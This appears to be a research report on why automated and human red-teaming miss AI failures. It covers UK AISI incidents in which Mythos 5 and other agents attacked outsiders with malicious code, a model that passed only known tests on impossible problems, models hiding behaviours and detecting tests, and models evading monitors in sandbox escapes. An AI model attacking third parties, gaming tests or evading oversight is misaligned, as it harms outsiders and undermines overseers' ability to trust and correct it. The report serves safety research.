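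UK AISI's earlier alignment tests, described by Souly, Kirk and colleagues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The tests found no confirmed cases, but they provided no evidence about attacks on outsiders. In the July test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and in the worst case it used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. UK AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. It has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for anything similar, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

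Short tests may partly explain why flaws are discovered late. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, so a 24-hour review would end before the longest of them did.

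### Easy to reproduce once somebody knew where to look

The first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs among the 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was common under those conditions, but the conditions were rare and included both a task with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic had never tested this combination, so repeating its existing tests more times would probably have done little to reveal the failure.

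A safety test made up of questions would not have helped much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst UK AISI incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample.

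UK AISI then turned the incident into a standard automated test. An AI system wrote 100 simulated scenarios, and the researchers measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

Opus 4.8 is older than Mythos 5, so its result suggests that the flaw existed before the model that made it widely known. Anthropic's fourth incident also suggests this, since it involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. If all these cases belong to one class of flaw, the discovery lag for that class was at least six months. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test.

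The new test has already found the behaviour in a model before its public release, without anyone outside the simulation having to be attacked first. On 28 September 2026, two months after UK AISI noticed the original attacks, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may behave differently outside a simulation.

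## Failures that automated attackers are poor at finding

UK AISI could turn the July attacks into a routine test only because people had already seen them. Somebody then had to tell the automated system what to look for. An automated search needs five things, including a stated goal, and is likely to miss certain flaws if it lacks any of them.

| What the search needs | In the email assistant example | What the search tends to miss without it |
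|---|---|---|
| A stated goal | Get a private file sent to an outside address | Harms that nobody has listed |
| A way to reach the flaw | The body of one incoming email | Flaws that depend on other channels or rare conditions |
| Informative feedback | What the assistant did after each failed attempt | Flaws that give no sign until an attempt succeeds |
| A success check | A program that sees whether the file left | Damage that the program doesn't measure |
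| A faithful setting | A simulated mailbox that the model treats as real | Behaviour that appears only in real use |

Some of these limits are structural and would remain even for a far more capable attacker. Better models or better tests could remove the others. Human testers need most of the same five things, so they may also miss the failures that automation misses.

### Harms that nobody has listed

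*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most automated red-teaming projects never list the harms they are looking for. Instead, the choice of judge determines which harms count. The judge is usually a content-safety model trained to recognise things like offensive text and criminal activity. Few of its training examples involve stolen data or malicious code, so an attacker trained on its scores gets little credit for exposing those harms. The attacker may also learn to elicit only the easiest harm, such as profanity, even though the judge would recognise others.

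Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small language model to attack other language models, using goals described in ordinary language. After training, it succeeded more often than before on goals held out of the training, including some that content-safety data rarely cover. An attacker can therefore look for harms it hasn't practised on. But people wrote each new goal, and each one came with an existing detector to check the result.

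A language model can also suggest goals, so this limit is partly one of current attackers. Deciding whether a suggestion describes a real harm is harder to automate, and a more capable attacker would not settle it, because the answer depends on what the product is for and what people will tolerate.

People have an advantage here because they can object to something that nobody asked them to check. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that test results had looked good, but none of the release tests had tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway. The advantage therefore helps only if somebody acts on a vague complaint.

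### Flaws out of the attacker's reach

In each exercise, OpenAI lets GPT-Red change only one tool response or one set of unimportant files, and usually chooses the location in advance. This restriction keeps the attacks realistic, but it excludes weaknesses that appear only when material from two sources interacts.

Testers could allow more channels, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent that reads from 20 sources has 190 pairs of channels and 1,140 groups of three. Rare conditions add to the problem, as they did in the July incidents.

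The restriction to one channel is a current limit, but the growth in combinations is inherent to the problem and affects people too. Both people and capable models can guess which combinations look dangerous. The contests between GPT-Red and human red-teamers don't show which guesses better, because the organisers chose the channel for both.

### Flaws that give no clue

An attacker can learn from a failed attempt only if the failure gives it some information. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-Red had to discover a four-digit PIN that the target was meant to keep secret. It divided the possible PINs into groups and used the target's responses to narrow them down. Answers to 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one PIN out of 10,000. An attacker that can only guess one PIN at a time, and learns only whether each guess is right, needs about 5,000 guesses on average.

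A longer secret is impractical to guess. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to prove that no practical search can find some flaws. In their scenario, a customer pays an outsider to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by slightly changing any input, while the model behaves normally for everyone else.

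How well the backdoor is hidden depends on what the observer can see and on which mathematical problems are hard:

- **An observer who can only query the model.** If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient observer can find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ, except with negligible probability.
- **An observer who can inspect the whole model and its training data.** For certain simple models built from random features, no efficient observer can tell whether there is a backdoor. This result assumes that specific problems, such as one related to the mathematics of lattices, are hard to solve.

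An observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. This definition includes people, fuzzers and language models. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion keys a second would take about 10^22 years.

This limit is inherent, so it applies to human testers too. But the theorem concerns deliberate sabotage of classifiers, and it doesn't show that accidental flaws in a chatbot are equally well hidden. Most accidental flaws are probably easier to detect, since a model's partial compliance with a request gives the attacker information. To guard against planted backdoors, a customer would do better to control who trains the model, and how, than to rely on searching it afterwards.

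### Hidden behaviours

An audit can also miss behaviour that is far easier to detect than such a backdoor. To count the misses, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench*, which have 14 known hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. This made four models per behaviour.

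An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each target and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

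The 58% figure probably overstates how well the tool would do in real audits. It did best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, and accidental flaws don't usually come with such documents. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and given a stronger form of training against confessing. Audits of those models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

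Many audits failed even though the necessary evidence was available. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue plain text without the helper model, it never did so. Other tools distracted it. One supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With these summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often, and it spent half of those runs testing ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found a model's deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

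The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest. A hidden bias against AI regulation was one of the easier targets, but ordinary conversation exposed it in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, ten more runs would have about a 48% chance of finding it. A single run with a different tool, which describes the model's internal activity in words, would be more likely to find it, since that tool exposed the bias in 14 of 16 runs.

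These are mostly limits of current agents. A stronger agent might use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. No human teams audited these models, so it is unclear whether people would do better. The paper cites one earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, and another in which querying the models was not enough to identify those deliberately underperforming. Real auditors face a harder task than the agent did, since they don't know whether there is anything to find.

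### Attackers that repeat what works

An attacker can miss a flaw because it has stopped trying the kind of attack that would expose it. In November 2026, Tava measured how this happens in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, then learned from which ones had worked, with no reward for variety.

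To measure variety, Tava used a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The score is the average distance between attacks written for the same goal, divided by what that average was before training. A score of 0.5 means the attacks are half as spread out as they were before training.

| Set-up | Variety at iteration 12 | Variety at iteration 24 | Share of attacks that worked at iteration 24 |
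|---|---|---|---|
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender trains alongside the attacker | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender also trains, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a fixed defender had lost about half its variety, while the one facing a changing defender had lost only about a tenth. By iteration 24, their losses were almost equal, so changing the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

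Tava ran each set-up only once, so chance may explain part of the early difference. The fixed and changing defenders had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet the variety scores already differed by 0.16. Three earlier runs with a changing defender scored between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, which makes 0.891 look unusually high. Part of the decline also reflects longer attacks, and a measure based on exact wording showed no comparable fall.

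The likely cause is the reward. In all 72 training updates from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so each update favoured a narrower group. Near the end of the run with the fixed defender, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. By then the attacker's success rate had risen, and it could achieve all 26 test goals within eight attempts. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the search was improving.

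That developer might take much longer to find other flaws. If a strategy's share of attempts falls from 5% to 0.5%, finding a flaw that only this strategy exposes takes ten times as long on average.

OpenAI's early attackers narrowed in the same way, so it trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. Defenders that resisted different kinds of attack were especially useful, because no single strategy could beat them all. In OpenAI's trials, attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were more likely to end up using only a few strategies, and they did worse against unfamiliar models. However, OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks largely by reading examples, and it gives no score comparable to Tava's.

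Another remedy is to require variety in the search. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their system to keep its attacks different from one another and to find failures in all six of its categories, such as data theft and misuse of tools. The system found 47 flaws in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, while human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The paper reports that the variety requirement stopped the system from relying on templates, and that the category requirement stopped it from neglecting whole categories.

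Narrowing looks like a limit of current attackers, since developers can change what they reward. But the category requirement works only for categories that somebody has listed. People repeat themselves too, as they did in the Gray Swan contest, but a crowd starts from hundreds of different ideas, while copies of one attacker all start from the same ones.

### Errors in the success check

An automated search can find a flaw and then discard it because the judge scores the attack as a failure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic judges the same 1,040 responses to attacks on two older Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. For a single model, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

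The judges agreed on 928 of the responses, most of which were obvious failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes, so automatic judges were least dependable on the successes.

Judges missed some successful attacks because their lists of harms were incomplete. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes, including 23 responses to requests for misinformation, for which it has no category. It also flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier, which Tava used to reward the attacker, missed 21 successes, many of them fake news or fake reviews. An attacker trained with that judge would get little reward for exposing such failures and would learn to pursue others.

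The labels come from one person, and others might have labeled some cases differently. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. The way success is judged can greatly change the results. In an older comparison cited in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a judge that looked for certain phrases gave one jailbreak a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge gave it rates as high as 43%.

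False alarms can hide flaws too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes. The test was hard because it included only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Accuracy across all responses would be higher, because most are plain refusals.

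A judge's false alarms do the most damage when an attacker makes many attempts and stops at the first apparent success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, at least one false alarm is almost certain after 10,000 attempts. The search then records a flaw that doesn't exist and may stop before it reaches a real one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal before stopping.

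Programs also misjudge what counts as a violation. In one OpenAI exercise where the rules banned Unicode symbols, an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often use such ambiguous cases.

Automatic judges do much better when an attack leaves evidence of what happened. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, people checked 100 records of completed runs, including logs and files the agent produced. The automatic judge agreed with them in 96 cases, and all four errors were false alarms. Judge error therefore seems to be largely a current limit when success is an action, such as sending a file. When success means producing harmful text, part of the limit is structural, because people also disagree about what is harmful. A person may be better than an automatic judge at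 recognising an obvious joke, but can't tell whether a technical answer is dangerous without knowing the subject.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Some harms do not show up in any single response, so a judge that reads responses one at a time would miss them. If a chatbot made its users slightly more dependent on it each week, every reply might pass a safety check, and the harm would become visible only after months of use.

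A short test can still reveal the underlying tendency. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably found the models that tried to build an emotional bond with the user, because they did so in ordinary replies. It had more trouble with a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Simulated users can hold very long conversations in a few minutes, so developers can probably improve tests for behaviour that changes over a conversation. They can't be as confident in simulations of how a year of use affects a person. This part of the limit is inherent, and human red-teamers face it too because they rarely test a product for a year. Studies that follow real users would be more informative, but they detect harm only after it has begun.

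### Rules that nobody wrote down

Software has a similar problem with logic flaws, in which a program runs as written but allows something its owner didn't intend. For example, a hospital system might let any nurse open the records of patients on other wards. That could be a missing permission check or a deliberate choice for emergencies. The program doesn't crash in either case, and the code alone may not show which it is.

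CyberGym and the AI Cyber Challenge provide little evidence about flaws such as broken permissions or business rules, because both relied on crashes or other misbehaviour that a tool could detect. The shares of flaws found in those tests therefore don't apply to flaws of this kind.

AI can still find many logic flaws, judging by Mosk's finding that disclosures of logic flaws rose about as much as those of memory flaws. A model can often infer a program's purpose from its documentation, its function names, or how similar programs work.

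This limit is probably temporary where the owner's intention can be inferred, but it will probably persist where the owner has never decided what the rule should be. People do better if they can ask the owner or know the business, as a nurse would in the hospital example. Developers could reduce that advantage by writing down who may do what, so that an automated search could check for violations.

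### Models that suspect a test

Even when all the other conditions are met, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

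Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the setting is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. A developer who ran 1,000 cases would see about four failures instead of 100, and might treat them as noise.

Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, since both GPT-6 Astra and Claude attacked while saying that what they saw was fabricated or simulated. A test can therefore overstate a danger as well as understate it. The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how much its behaviour changed as a result.

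Researchers mostly detect whether a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning. This is becoming less reliable, and a model may recognise a test without writing about it. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

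More realistic tests, such as those that use real tool responses and data, can reduce this problem. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a safe test can't cause the real harm, and a sufficiently capable model might always detect that difference. Human testers have the same problem if they use the same artificial setting. People who monitor real use avoid it, but they find failures only after they happen.

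### What the cryptography findings change

Recent work in cryptography suggests that automated search can find weaknesses in a design as well as small coding mistakes. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in December 2026, reports that the companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, and that these pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

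If the weaknesses are in the encryption methods themselves, and not just in programs that use them, they are design flaws. Such a flaw could affect every correct implementation, and fuzzing would not reveal it as a crash. Experts also study widely used methods closely, so a weakness in one would be much harder to find than an old mistake in neglected code.

Cryptography is nevertheless unusually well suited to automated search. Designers state what an attacker must not be able to do, such as recover a key faster than by trying every possibility. Their designs are normally public, so an attacker can study them in full. Mathematicians can check a claimed attack by proof, and can often run it against a weakened version. An AI system can work on such a problem for weeks without anyone having to judge whether the result is harmful.

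The findings therefore weaken the claim that AI cannot discover deep flaws, but they have little bearing on harms that nobody has defined. Mosk's results on flaws that depend on a program's purpose are more relevant to such harms, because the rules those flaws break are often unwritten. The fake chain-of-thought attack is also relevant because it exploits a weakness in how models tell speakers apart, although OpenAI had given GPT-Red the goals that led to the attack.

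Progress in cryptography could shift one of the structural limits, because the proof that backdoors can be undetectable assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. An AI system that solved one of these problems efficiently could expose backdoors that rely on that problem being hard. The restrictions on access make it difficult for outsiders to judge how long the weaknesses reported in December had gone unnoticed, or whether people were close to finding them.
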